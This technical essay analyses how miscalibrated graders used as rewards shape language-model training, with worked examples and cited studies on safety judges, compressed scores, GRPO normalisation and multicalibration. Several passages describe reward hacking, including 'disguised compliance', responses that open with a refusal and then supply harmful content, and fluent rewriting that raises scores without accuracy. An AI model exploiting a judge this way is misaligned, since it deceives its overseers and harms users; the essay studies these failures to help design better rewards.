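True quality changes at the rate Cov(p, q). This is positive at first because training removes open compliance, which is low quality and gets a low score. Once open compliance is gone, the agent chooses between refusals, which score 0.95, and disguised compliance, which scores 0.99. Disguised compliance is worse but scores higher, so the covariance is negative and further training lowers quality while the score keeps rising.

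This grader's ECE under the base policy is only 0.028, because it is off by 0.94 on 3% of responses and right about the rest. A uniformly overconfident grader with a = 2 would have a higher ECE on the same responses, 0.047, but it would lead the agent to refuse almost every time, which is the best response available. Choosing the grader with the lower ECE would therefore mean choosing the harmful one. Like the Brier loss, ECE gives little weight to a large error on a rare response.

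A bad response attracts the agent only if it scores higher than the good ones, or is at least easier to produce at a similar score. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments with right-or-wrong rewards where the checking program wrongly accepted answers that contained a trigger. When the program accepted every answer with the trigger "python", training collapsed. At an acceptance rate of 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the agent no longer exploited the trigger, and its progress was close to normal.

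Sometimes a good and a bad response earn the same reward. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a program for checking mathematics that tolerates a fixed relative error. It rejects all answers that are off by one when the correct number is below 10,000, and accepts them when it is 10,000 or more. For these larger numbers, an answer that is off by one earns as much as the exact answer. Since the agent can't choose how large the correct number is, it never gains by being wrong, but it has no incentive to be exact when the number is large.

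Averages hide local overconfidence in practice too. *Escalate or Close* (2026) cites Liu's finding that, in security decisions, a model can have a low average calibration error and still confidently label attacks safe. *Lev-3B* (2026) describes a model that classifies computer logs as normal or anomalous. The model was confident about 98% of sessions and wrong about only 2% of those, but 2,105 of its confident errors were missed anomalies and 84 were false alarms. Likewise, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE in Hu's main ranking but missed 54% of the harmful text.

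The direction of these errors matters because undeserved approval draws an agent toward bad responses, whereas a confident false alarm lowers the reward for good responses and drives the agent away from them. Undeserved approval seems to be common among judges. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that language models rating the relevance of search results erred much more often by rating too high than too low, and that their confidence was a poor guide to which ratings were right.

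### A probabilistic safety judge as the reward

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of an overconfident grader as a reward. The grader, a commercial decision model called Jev, returned the probability that a response was harmful. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.93, a cut-off they chose so that, on 100 labelled responses, at least 95% of confident verdicts were right.

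Before any training, they checked Jev on 1,609 human-labelled responses, 267 of them harmful. Jev's ECE was 0.014. It confidently passed 30 of the harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one.

Those 30 misses are compatible with good calibration. Jev was confident about roughly 1,300 responses, and at least 1,060 of those must have been passes, so fewer than 3% of its confident passes were harmful. A judge that gave each of those passes a 97% chance of being safe would be almost perfectly calibrated. But an agent could learn what the 30 harmful responses have in common and produce more like them.

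To find out, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses to each prompt. Harmful requests made up 40% of the prompts. On these, the reward in one version was the grader's probability that the response was safe. In another version, tested only on Llama, the reward was 1 if that probability was above one half and 0 otherwise. On the other prompts, the models were rewarded for not refusing, and some runs also rewarded helpfulness.

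A second model, Qwen3Guard, labelled the responses during training without affecting the reward. Lee and colleagues used its labels to track the amount and share of passed harm. The amount is the percentage of all responses to harmful requests that Qwen3Guard labelled harmful and Jev confidently passed. The share is the percentage of the responses labelled harmful that Jev confidently passed. The table compares the first 50 steps with the second half of training for the two Llama runs of each kind. Attack success is the percentage of 300 harmful test requests that the model fulfilled after training. Before training, it was 28.7%.

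| Reward | Amount of passed harm | Share of harm passed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, seed 1 | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 4.0% |
| Probability, seed 2 | 1.74% → 1.30% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 15.3% |
| Probability + helpfulness, seed 1 | 1.25% → 0.47% | 16.1% → 15.2% | 1.7% |
| Probability + helpfulness, seed 2 | 1.43% → 0.47% | 10.9% → 27.8% | 3.3% |
| Thresholded, seed 1 | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 16.3% |
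| Thresholded, seed 2 | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 16.7% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs, across both models, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. Passed harm usually made up a larger share of the remaining harm, however, because training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed. The agent was producing fewer confidently passed harmful responses than before, although the share alone would have suggested that it was learning to exploit Jev.

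With the thresholded reward, the amount rose significantly in both runs. In the log-odds model, an overconfident grader approaches a pass/fail verdict at one half as *a* grows, so these runs show roughly what an extremely overconfident version of the same judge would teach. Part of the reason for the rise is probably that a pass/fail verdict discards the differences between responses that pass. On harmful requests, 92% of groups had eight equal rewards with the thresholded reward, and so taught the agent nothing, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability.

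The thresholded reward would have looked acceptable on attack success alone, which fell well below 28.7% in both runs. Attack success also separates the two rewards less clearly than the amount of passed harm does. Comparing attack success at a single checkpoint can mislead, because in the second probability run it was 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300.

Training on the probability reward also made answers less helpful. Another judge preferred the trained Llama's answers to the original model's on 23% and 34% of ordinary instructions. Adding the helpfulness term raised those figures to 59% and 53%. The term also helped Qwen, but the trained model stayed below 50%.

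### How far the evidence goes

The result was less reassuring when Lee and colleagues trained Llama on the probability from a different judge, the open safety classifier WildGuard. Passed harm stayed almost the same according to Qwen3Guard. According to a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, it rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and by a smaller amount in the other. Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 responses as unsafe. The finding that passed harm fell under Jev's reward depends mainly on Qwen3Guard's labels, although those from gpt-oss-120b supported it in 10 of the 11 runs.

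A human audit suggests that the reference models can also err in the opposite direction, by flagging harmless responses. Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability and a stronger KL penalty. Of the 60 responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13.3% were harmful by the final label, with a confidence interval of 5% to 23%. Counting a response as harmful if either person said so raises the figure to 33.3%. The two people agreed only slightly more often than chance and never both called any of the 60 harmful, so many of these cases may be ambiguous. Because the audit covered only those steps, it can't show whether the amount of harm Jev passed rose or fell.

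The study used two judges as rewards, two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and two seeds for each main condition. That is enough to show that the form of the reward can matter when the judge stays the same, but too few to estimate how often an agent finds a judge's blind spot.

Adding more judges may not reveal the blind spot either. In the audit, people labelled ten confidently passed responses as harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each. The two open safety classifiers that Lee and colleagues checked before training each repeated about half of Jev's 30 confident misses. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have repeated about three or four. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar overlap outside safety. They gave three language-model judges 84 cases in which Jev had made its most confident errors rating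 essays, dialogues and other answers. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors.

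## What does a grader that avoids extreme scores teach?

A grader that avoids extreme scores squeezes its probabilities into a narrower band than the true ones. If it squeezes them evenly and its probability is the whole reward, the agent still learns the right behaviour, but more slowly. The agent can learn the wrong behaviour if the reward also includes something else, or if the band is so narrow that noise and rounding hide the differences between answers.

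### Linear compression

The simplest model of range compression is

p = c + k(q − c), with k between 0 and 1.

Here c is the only probability that the grader scores correctly, and the grader multiplies the difference between any two true probabilities by k. With c = 0.5 and k = 0.25, it scores true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 as 0.45 and 0.55, and all its scores lie between 0.375 and 0.625.

Under KL-regularised training, compression has the same effect as replacing β with kβ, as does any error that rescales the incentive. Suppose the base policy gives the two responses equally often. At β = 5, the agent gives the better response 88% of the time if trained with an accurate grader and 62% of the time if trained with the compressed one. Raising β to 20 with the compressed grader brings the rate back to 88%.

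A calibrated grader that can barely tell good responses from bad ones also gives scores near the middle. Suppose a compressed grader and a calibrated one each score half of all responses at 0.45 and half at 0.55. With the compressed grader, 30% of the responses scored 0.45 are good, as are 70% of those scored 0.55. For the calibrated grader, the shares are 45% and 55%. Both give the agent the same rewards, but quadrupling the gap between the two scores would correct the compressed grader and make the calibrated one overconfident.

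A reliability diagram distinguishes a calibrated grader from a compressed one because it plots outcomes against scores. The slope is 1 for the calibrated grader and 1/k, here 4, for the compressed one. Plotting scores against the truth does not distinguish them, because that slope is below 1 for both. For a calibrated grader, it equals the share of the variation in the truth that the scores explain.

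### Slower learning

In a plain policy gradient without a KL penalty, training with k = 0.25 takes four times as long. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the agent's responses to each prompt. Cutting every reward difference to a quarter cuts V to a sixteenth, which raises this lower bound by a factor of about 2.5. The bound is loose when the compression is even, but it applies to any reward model.

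They tested this with ArmoRM, a strong reward model, standing in for human judgment. They made a version of ArmoRM that ranked all responses the same way but gave them rewards that were closer together. They also trained five less accurate reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The training algorithm subtracted a baseline but did not divide by the standard deviation.

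| Reward | Reward variance | Pairs of the agent's responses ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model with the highest variance | 0.63 | 66% |
| Learned model with the lowest variance | 0.31 | 59% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one learned model did better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be both accurate and compressed, so they illustrate the theory more than they estimate the size of the effect.

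The less accurate models lost their advantage in longer training, because true quality levelled off sooner with them and could fall. Training with accurate models also usually reached a given true quality with less divergence from the base policy. Both results fit the kβ rule, under which compression means training takes more steps but moves in the same direction.

High variance alone does not make a reward model good. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models. Training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match.

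### A second reward term

Designers often add other terms to the grader's probability, such as a bonus for style or format. Suppose the worse of the two responses earns a style bonus of 0.15.

| | Accurate grader | Compressed grader (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the better response | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Reward for the worse response, with bonus | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Share of the better response at β = 5 | 78% | 44% |
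| Share of the better response at β = 20 | 99% | 27% |

The bonus is smaller than the true gap of 0.4 but larger than the compressed gap of 0.1, so the agent learns to give the worse response. In general, a bonus of b outweighs a true gap of Δq whenever kΔq < b, which here means k < 0.375. Raising β makes up for compression when the grader's score is the only reward, but here it makes the agent worse.

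A fixed reward for abstaining has a similar effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.6, compression raises the cut-off for answering from 0.6 to 0.9. If abstaining earns 0.65, the agent never answers, because no answer can score above 0.625.

Economists call this the multitask problem, after Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis of how to pay a worker who divides effort among several tasks. When pay depends heavily on an easily measured task, the worker shifts effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. For example, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that it can be best to make pay depend less on the measurable task, or even to pay a fixed wage.

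In the style example, correctness is rewarded too little. This is easier to fix than the economists' problem because uniform compression destroys no information. A designer who knows k can divide the grader's score differences by k, or multiply the bonus by k, which reduces it from 0.15 to 0.0375. If the scores also contain noise, dividing by k amplifies the noise too, and the economists' argument for weaker incentives applies again.

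In the extreme case, k is zero and differences in reward come only from the other term. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score for a plan with a test of whether executing the plan succeeds. If the judge gives every plan in a group the same score, the plans' ranking depends only on the test.

Multiplying the terms instead of adding them only partly helps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a quality reward by a measure of how much a response differs from the others in its group, because the two have different scales. Shrinking every quality reward by the same factor doesn't change how the products rank, but compression towards 0.5 changes the ratios between rewards. The better response's true probability is 2.3 times the worse one's, while its compressed score is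 only 1.2 times as high, so a diversity factor 1.5 times as large for the worse response reverses the order.

### Shrinkage in log-odds

A grader can also shrink its log-odds by a constant factor, as in the model of uniform overconfidence but with a below 1. With a = 0.5, it reports a true probability of 0.9 as 0.75 and 0.99 as 0.91. If the reward is the log-odds, this has the same effect as halving β. If the reward is the probability, the grader rewards some improvements too much and others too little.

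| Rise in true probability | Reward from an accurate grader | Reward with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.110 |

Small improvements earn too much reward when the true probability is below about 0.11 or above about 0.89, and too little in between. An agent trained on many prompts therefore puts too much effort into making good answers nearly certain, and too little into questions it gets right half the time.

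A grader that avoids extreme scores has the opposite effect on risk-taking from an overconfident one. It makes the agent too willing to gamble when the chance of success is above one half and too cautious when it is below. For example, an approach that always has a 0.8 chance of success earns a reward of 0.67, while an even gamble between chances of 0.55 and 0.98 earns 0.70 on average, although it succeeds only 76.5% of the time. Below one half, the agent prefers a steady 0.2 chance to an even gamble between 0.02 and 0.45, which succeeds more often.

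### How narrow is the band?

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, asked four models to score 597 clock drawings from 0 to 5. Clinicians use such drawings to screen for cognitive impairment. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised the share of true 5s scored correctly from 22% to 52%, but raised the share of true 0s scored correctly only from 35% to 41%.

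Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors at both ends of the scale to a habit of avoiding extreme scores. The scores at the bottom support this explanation. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two that deserved a 1, so it could tell them apart. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to 22 that deserved a 5. A habit of avoiding extremes would not by itself have changed the order of the drawings, so this looks more like an inability to tell 4s from 5s, which no rescaling can fix.

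The closest measurement of k comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Between responses to the same prompt, a 10-point difference in the reference score went with only a 1.8-point difference in GPT-5's score. That looks like severe compression, with k = 0.18.

But the correlation within a prompt was only 0.27, which suggests a different explanation. Dividing its square by the slope of 0.18 gives the slope in the other direction, about 0.4, so a 10-point difference in GPT-5's scores predicted a 4-point difference in the reference. If the grader were compressing its scores, the same difference would predict more than 10 points. GPT-5's scores therefore overstated the differences to expect in the reference, and stretching them would have made the rewards worse.

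How much of the scale a judge uses also depends on the model. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS judges used most of a 1–10 scale for solutions to research-level mathematics, while Qwen judges mostly gave scores near 10. A judge can also exaggerate differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked versions of code much as a person did, but the gap it reported between raw and refined code was 2.8 times as large. That comparison used one rater and 20 pairs.

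The same model can err in both directions, depending on how one obtains its score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 judges to rate responses from 1 to 10. Some judges gave average ratings between 7 and 8 even to responses that had lost a comparison. But when the researchers asked whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, most scores were close to 0 or 1. Switching from written ratings to word probabilities may therefore replace compressed scores with overconfident ones.

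### Tied scores

Judges that write down a number also tend to round it, and compression makes rounding hide larger differences between responses. With k = 0.25 and scores in steps of 0.05, a response's true probability has to rise by 0.2 to raise its score by one step. Two responses that round to the same score earn the same reward, and rescaling cannot separate them.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured how often this happens. Three judges scored 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in several formats. On the 0–100 scale, they used 33 to 37 different values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. The effective number of levels in the table is the number of equally common scores that would produce as many ties.

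| Format | Effective number of levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

A scale with twenty times as many levels as the 1–5 scale therefore had, in effect, only two to three times as many. These figures apply to judges that output their single most likely score. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, removes most ties.

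A grader sometimes gives the same score to outputs that differ in ways that matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) compares different transcriptions of the same table. When two transcriptions differed by more than 0.05 on a standard similarity measure, the judge still gave them the same score 42% of the time on one dataset and 24% on another.

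A judge that gives two responses the same score may still be able to tell which is better. Landesberg found ties in 60% of 7,000 pairs when GPT-5 scored each response separately. When asked directly which response was better, GPT-5 called only 4% of the pairs ties. Among pairs with tied scores but different reference scores, it almost always chose one response in the direct comparison, and 78.5% of those choices were right, so much of the information had been lost when GPT-5 turned its judgment into a score.

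Finer scores seem to help in reinforcement learning, although the evidence is mixed. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents on medical and scientific questions, with judges giving either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings and produced better agents in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, they did so in seven of eight, even though that judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

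When Gondara and colleagues instead used the scores to choose examples for supervised training, they found no reliable difference between formats. Their experiment could detect only differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points or more in win rate.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes k, but only if the scores contain no noise. Now add noise εᵢ with variance τ² to each compressed score. The advantage of response i is then approximately

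[k(qᵢ − q̄) + (εᵢ − ε̄)] / √(k² Var(q) + τ²).

If the noise shrinks along with the differences, compression still does no harm. If the noise stays the same size, as rounding errors do, it makes up a growing share of the advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the chance that a response one standard deviation from its group's average gets an advantage with the right sign. The table applies both formulas to groups of eight, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in true probability and 0.05 in noise.

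| k | Share of the advantages' variance due to real differences | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 67% |

Noise of this size is realistic. Zheng and colleagues reworded travel plans without changing their content. For good and middling plans that had to suit eight people, the scores of three judges varied with a standard deviation of about one point on a ten-point scale. Some of this variation is worse than random noise, because the agent chooses how to present a plan and can learn which presentation scores higher.

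The division changes how much each group counts. It leaves the figures in the table unchanged, because it scales the signal and the noise in a group equally. As in the earlier group of eight wrong answers, it can turn tiny differences into full-size advantages, even if those differences are only noise. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that the division keeps only the sign of the difference when a group has two responses. A gap of 0.001 then counts as much as one of 0.4. More generally, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, all else being equal, the variance of the normalised gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance.

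Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without the division on 10,000 chat prompts, using a reward model whose scores were continuous and noisy. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6% and the win rate on a creative-writing test from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

The division can help when rewards are reliable. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that dividing acts like adapting the step size to each prompt, and reports faster learning on two sets of math problems. The benefit was largest in the middle of training and on harder prompts.

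*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why right-or-wrong rewards are safer. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the rewards' standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the scale by a factor of at most 1.51. When rewards average many people's votes, the standard deviation has no such minimum. If one person in 40 recommended a film, that single vote can count as much after the division as a unanimous recommendation. One run with averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with a control on response length, trained normally and did better with the division than without it. The paper therefore describes this amplification of small differences as a worst case.

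### Normalising two rewards

When the reward has two terms, dividing their sum by its standard deviation does not undo compression. In the style example, the worse response still has the higher total, 0.60 against 0.55, so it gets the positive advantage. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ichihara and colleagues that GRPO with several objectives favours whichever reward varies most. Compression reduces the variance of the grader's reward by a factor of k².

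*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them, which cancels k when the score has no noise. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
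| Each reward normalised separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

So removing the division, which helped with a single noisy reward, can cause training to neglect one of two rewards completely. But normalising each reward separately discards the true size of each difference. In the style example, the two responses get correctness advantages of +1 and −1 and style advantages of −1 and +1, which cancel exactly even with an accurate grader. The designer then has to set weights that reflect how much correctness should count relative to style.

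Small extra rewards are most dangerous when attempts tie on the main reward. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in a text-based game, with a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for getting better at predicting what they would see next. In groups where every attempt failed, most of the remaining variation came from the extra reward, and the division enlarged it to full size. The agents' success rate ended at 0% or 1% whether the extra reward's weight was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. Removing only the division brought the success rate back to the level of training without the extra reward.

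Under GRPO, a grader that gives every answer to a prompt the same score can also let a style bonus of 0.001 determine the whole update for that prompt.

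## What happens when the grader is right on average but wrong about particular groups?

A grader can be perfectly calibrated across all responses while scoring one kind too high and another too low, because the two errors cancel in the average. If the agent can turn a response of the second kind into one of the first, it can raise its reward without becoming more accurate. Otherwise, the errors usually do no harm unless the agent can abstain or put in less effort.

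### A calibrated grader that overpays fluency

Suppose an agent answers a prompt in a fluent style half the time and in a plain style the other half. In each style, the grader scores half the responses at 0.7 and half at 0.5.

| Style | Score | Share that are right | Grading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 0.7 | 60% | +0.1 |
| Plain | 0.7 | 80% | −0.1 |
| Fluent | 0.5 | 40% | +0.1 |
| Plain | 0.5 | 60% | −0.1 |

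When the two styles are combined, 70% of the responses scored at 0.7 are right and 50% of those scored at 0.5 are right, so the grader's ECE is zero. Separate reliability diagrams for the two styles would show the error, with the points for fluent responses 0.1 below the diagonal and those for plain responses 0.1 above it.

A plain response with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.5, while a fluent response with the same chance earns 0.7. Rewriting the plain response fluently therefore raises its reward by 0.2 without making it more likely to be right.

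Exact KL-regularised training cannot exploit this error, because it reweights responses only by their scores. Among responses scored at 0.7, it reweights the plain ones, which are scored too low, by the same factor as the fluent ones, which are scored too high. At β = 10, the average score and the accuracy both rise from 60% to 68%, and half of the responses are still fluent.

But a neural network does not adjust each response separately. It can learn a habit, such as writing fluently, and apply it to responses it would otherwise have written plainly. Suppose the agent chooses a response's content first and then its style. A quarter of its drafts are weak (right 40% of the time), half are middling (60%) and a quarter are strong (80%). It writes the weak drafts fluently, the strong ones plainly and the middling ones either way, which produces the table above.

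Fluency raises the score of a middling draft by 0.2. If the agent makes all its drafts fluent, and the grader still scores fluent responses 0.1 too high, the average score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while accuracy stays at 60%. Strong drafts now score 0.9. The grader never gave that score under the base policy, so its calibration under that policy implied nothing about how accurate a score of 0.9 would be.

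Accuracy falls when making an answer more fluent also makes it less likely to be correct. If the grader overrates fluent answers by 0.10 and underrates plain ones by 0.10, polishing a plain draft can lower its chance of being correct from 0.80 to 0.65 and still raise its reward from 0.70 to 0.75. The agent gains from any such rewrite that lowers the true probability by less than 0.20.

### Patients who are cheap for their risk score

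American health insurers have faced a similar incentive for two decades. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays private insurers a fixed amount for each person in their Medicare Advantage plans. The amount is meant to match what that person would have cost in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service. Until 2004 it depended mostly on demographics such as age and sex, which explained about 1% of the variation in spending. Medicare then phased in a risk score based on about seventy disease categories, which explained 11%.

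*How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) uses an example with three equally common types of patient to show how a more informative score can increase overpayments.

| Patient | Cost | Payment without risk scores | Payment with risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Cancer, in remission | 6 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Cancer, in chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | 9.5 |

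Both payment rules are right on average at every payment level. Insurers must accept anyone who applies, but they can use advertising and extra benefits to attract particular people. In the example, attracting healthy people costs an insurer 1 per person, and attracting one type of cancer patient costs 2. Without risk scores, the insurer profits most by attracting healthy people, earning 2 on each. With risk scores, it profits most by attracting cancer patients in remission, earning 1.5 on each. The government's overpayment per person rises from 3 to 3.5.

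The survey data that Brown and colleagues analysed fit this account. After 2003, people who joined the private plans had higher risk scores than earlier joiners but lower costs for a given score, relative to people who stayed in the traditional programme. Before the change, Hispanic patients cost about $1,200 less than the payment for them. Afterwards, Hispanic patients with a history of heart failure cost about $3,500 less. Costs vary more among sicker people, so a high score leaves more room for overpayment. The payment for someone with a risk score of 0.5 can exceed that person's cost by at most $3,500, but an insurer that avoids the costliest tenth of people with a score of 2 gains more than $5,000 on each of the rest.

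Overall, overpayments rose by about 9% of average Medicare spending per person. The dollar total is less certain. Brown and colleagues put overpayments for 2006 at $30 billion in one 2011 draft and $23 billion in another.

Park, Basu and colleagues later found, in *Service-Level Selection*, that the reform made plans less likely to avoid high-cost patients. They describe the evidence that insurers responded strategically as suggestive, and the reform's overall effect on selection as debatable.

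The overpayments continue. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that Medicare will spend 14%, or $76 billion, more on plan members in 2026 than the traditional programme would have spent on them. It attributes roughly 11 of those percentage points to selection, meaning that members cost less than their risk scores predict. This is like choosing the overpaid responses at each score. Most of the rest comes from coding. Where a doctor in the traditional programme records diabetes, a plan may record diabetes with complications, which raises the payment without any change in the patient. Coding is therefore the closer parallel to rewriting a plain response fluently.

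Insurers dispute these figures. Buck's memorandum for an industry group, *MedPAC* (2026), cites a government analysis that puts the effect of coding at only 1.5% to 2%. This objection doesn't address the larger estimate for selection. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* adds that the total also reflects quality bonuses and higher payment rates in low-spending counties, so not all of it comes from errors in the scores.

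### Calibration within every group

Medicare's reform made payments accurate for more groups of patients, but insurers could still see differences that the formula left out. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed multicalibration for research on fairness. It requires predictions to be calibrated within every group that a specified kind of rule can identify. Without it, a lender could assign every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would deny loans to members who could repay.

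The definition needs a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. In each group S, and at each score v, the average prediction must lie within α of the average true probability:

|E[p − q | p = v, response in S]| ≤ α.

The definition allows exceptions for a share α of each group. A group can be anything a rule can pick out from the prompt and response, such as "longer than 200 words" or "a fluent answer to a legal question".

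The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose repairs a grader one patch at a time.

1. Start with any set of predictions, such as 0.5 for every response.
2. For each group and each score, compare the average prediction with the share of labelled responses that are good.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all the predictions in that group at that score by the difference.
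4. Repeat until every combination of group and score that is large enough to check passes.

The patching has to be repeated because groups overlap, so a patch for long responses can disturb the calibration of legal ones. It must eventually end because each patch lowers the mean squared grading error, which cannot fall below zero. If the averages are exact, each patch lowers the error by the squared gap multiplied by the share of responses it affects. In the two-style example, each of the four patches closes a gap of 0.1 for a quarter of the responses, which lowers the error by 0.0025. Together they remove the entire error of 0.01. A response with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.6 in either style, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting it in the other style.

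Multicalibration does little harm to accuracy, since any patch that substantially changes the predictions also improves them. Its main drawbacks are the labels and computation it needs. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises 45-fold when the tolerance halves and almost threefold when the smallest group is half as common. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time must in general grow faster than that logarithm, as some power of the number of groups.

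Small groups are also hard to check. With 25 labelled responses in a group at one score, chance alone moves the share of good ones by about 0.1, as much as the whole error in the two-style example. With 400, chance moves it by about 0.025. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides each group's measured error by the size of the error that chance would produce, and reports the largest ratio. Without that adjustment, its measure was mostly noise.

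### Which changes in behaviour a multicalibrated grader survives

Training changes how often each kind of response occurs, so a grader that was accurate on the base policy's responses can be wrong on average about the trained agent's. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) study the same problem in surveys, where researchers use data from one population to predict an average in another. They prove that a multicalibrated predictor does about as well as the standard method, which reweights the original data separately for each new population.

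The core of the argument is short. Let w be the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability, π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). Then the gap between the trained agent's true quality and its average score is

E[c − p] = E₀[w (c − p)],

where E₀ is an average under the base policy, as before. If the grader's errors average out to within α for every weighting in some collection, and w belongs to that collection, the gap is at most α. If w only resembles a member of the collection, the gap can grow by at most the average difference between the two weightings. This requires less than full multicalibration, because only each group's average error has to be small, not its error at every score.

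The guarantee for calibrated graders covers the case where w depends only on the score. If w also depends on style, the grader has to be calibrated within each style. Suppose the agent in the two-style example keeps its usual fluent responses and stops writing plain ones, so w is 2 for fluent responses and 0 for plain ones. Its average score stays at 0.6, but its accuracy falls to 50%. The formula gives the same gap of 0.1, because half of the base policy's responses have a weight of 2 and an error of 0.1, and the other half have a weight of 0.

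Three conditions limit what this guarantees for an agent:

- A response with given features must have the same chance of being good before and after training. The full text of a mathematical answer settles whether it is correct, so this holds for full texts, but it can fail for a summary such as length.
- The base policy must already write the relevant responses. In the two-style example it never writes a strong draft fluently, so no reweighting of its output can produce one, and no patch can correct its score.
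- The list of groups must cover what the agent can vary. If the list includes long answers but not padded ones, the agent can learn to pad. The grader may be right about long answers on average and still overpay the padded ones.

Kim and colleagues tested multicalibration by using one American health survey to predict the share of people in another who would die within 15 years. The share was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. An ordinary predictive model's estimate for the second survey was off by 1.1 percentage points, and the same model's estimate after multicalibration was off by 0.5. Multicalibration reduced the error in 11 of 12 demographic subgroups, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 points for people aged 75 and over.

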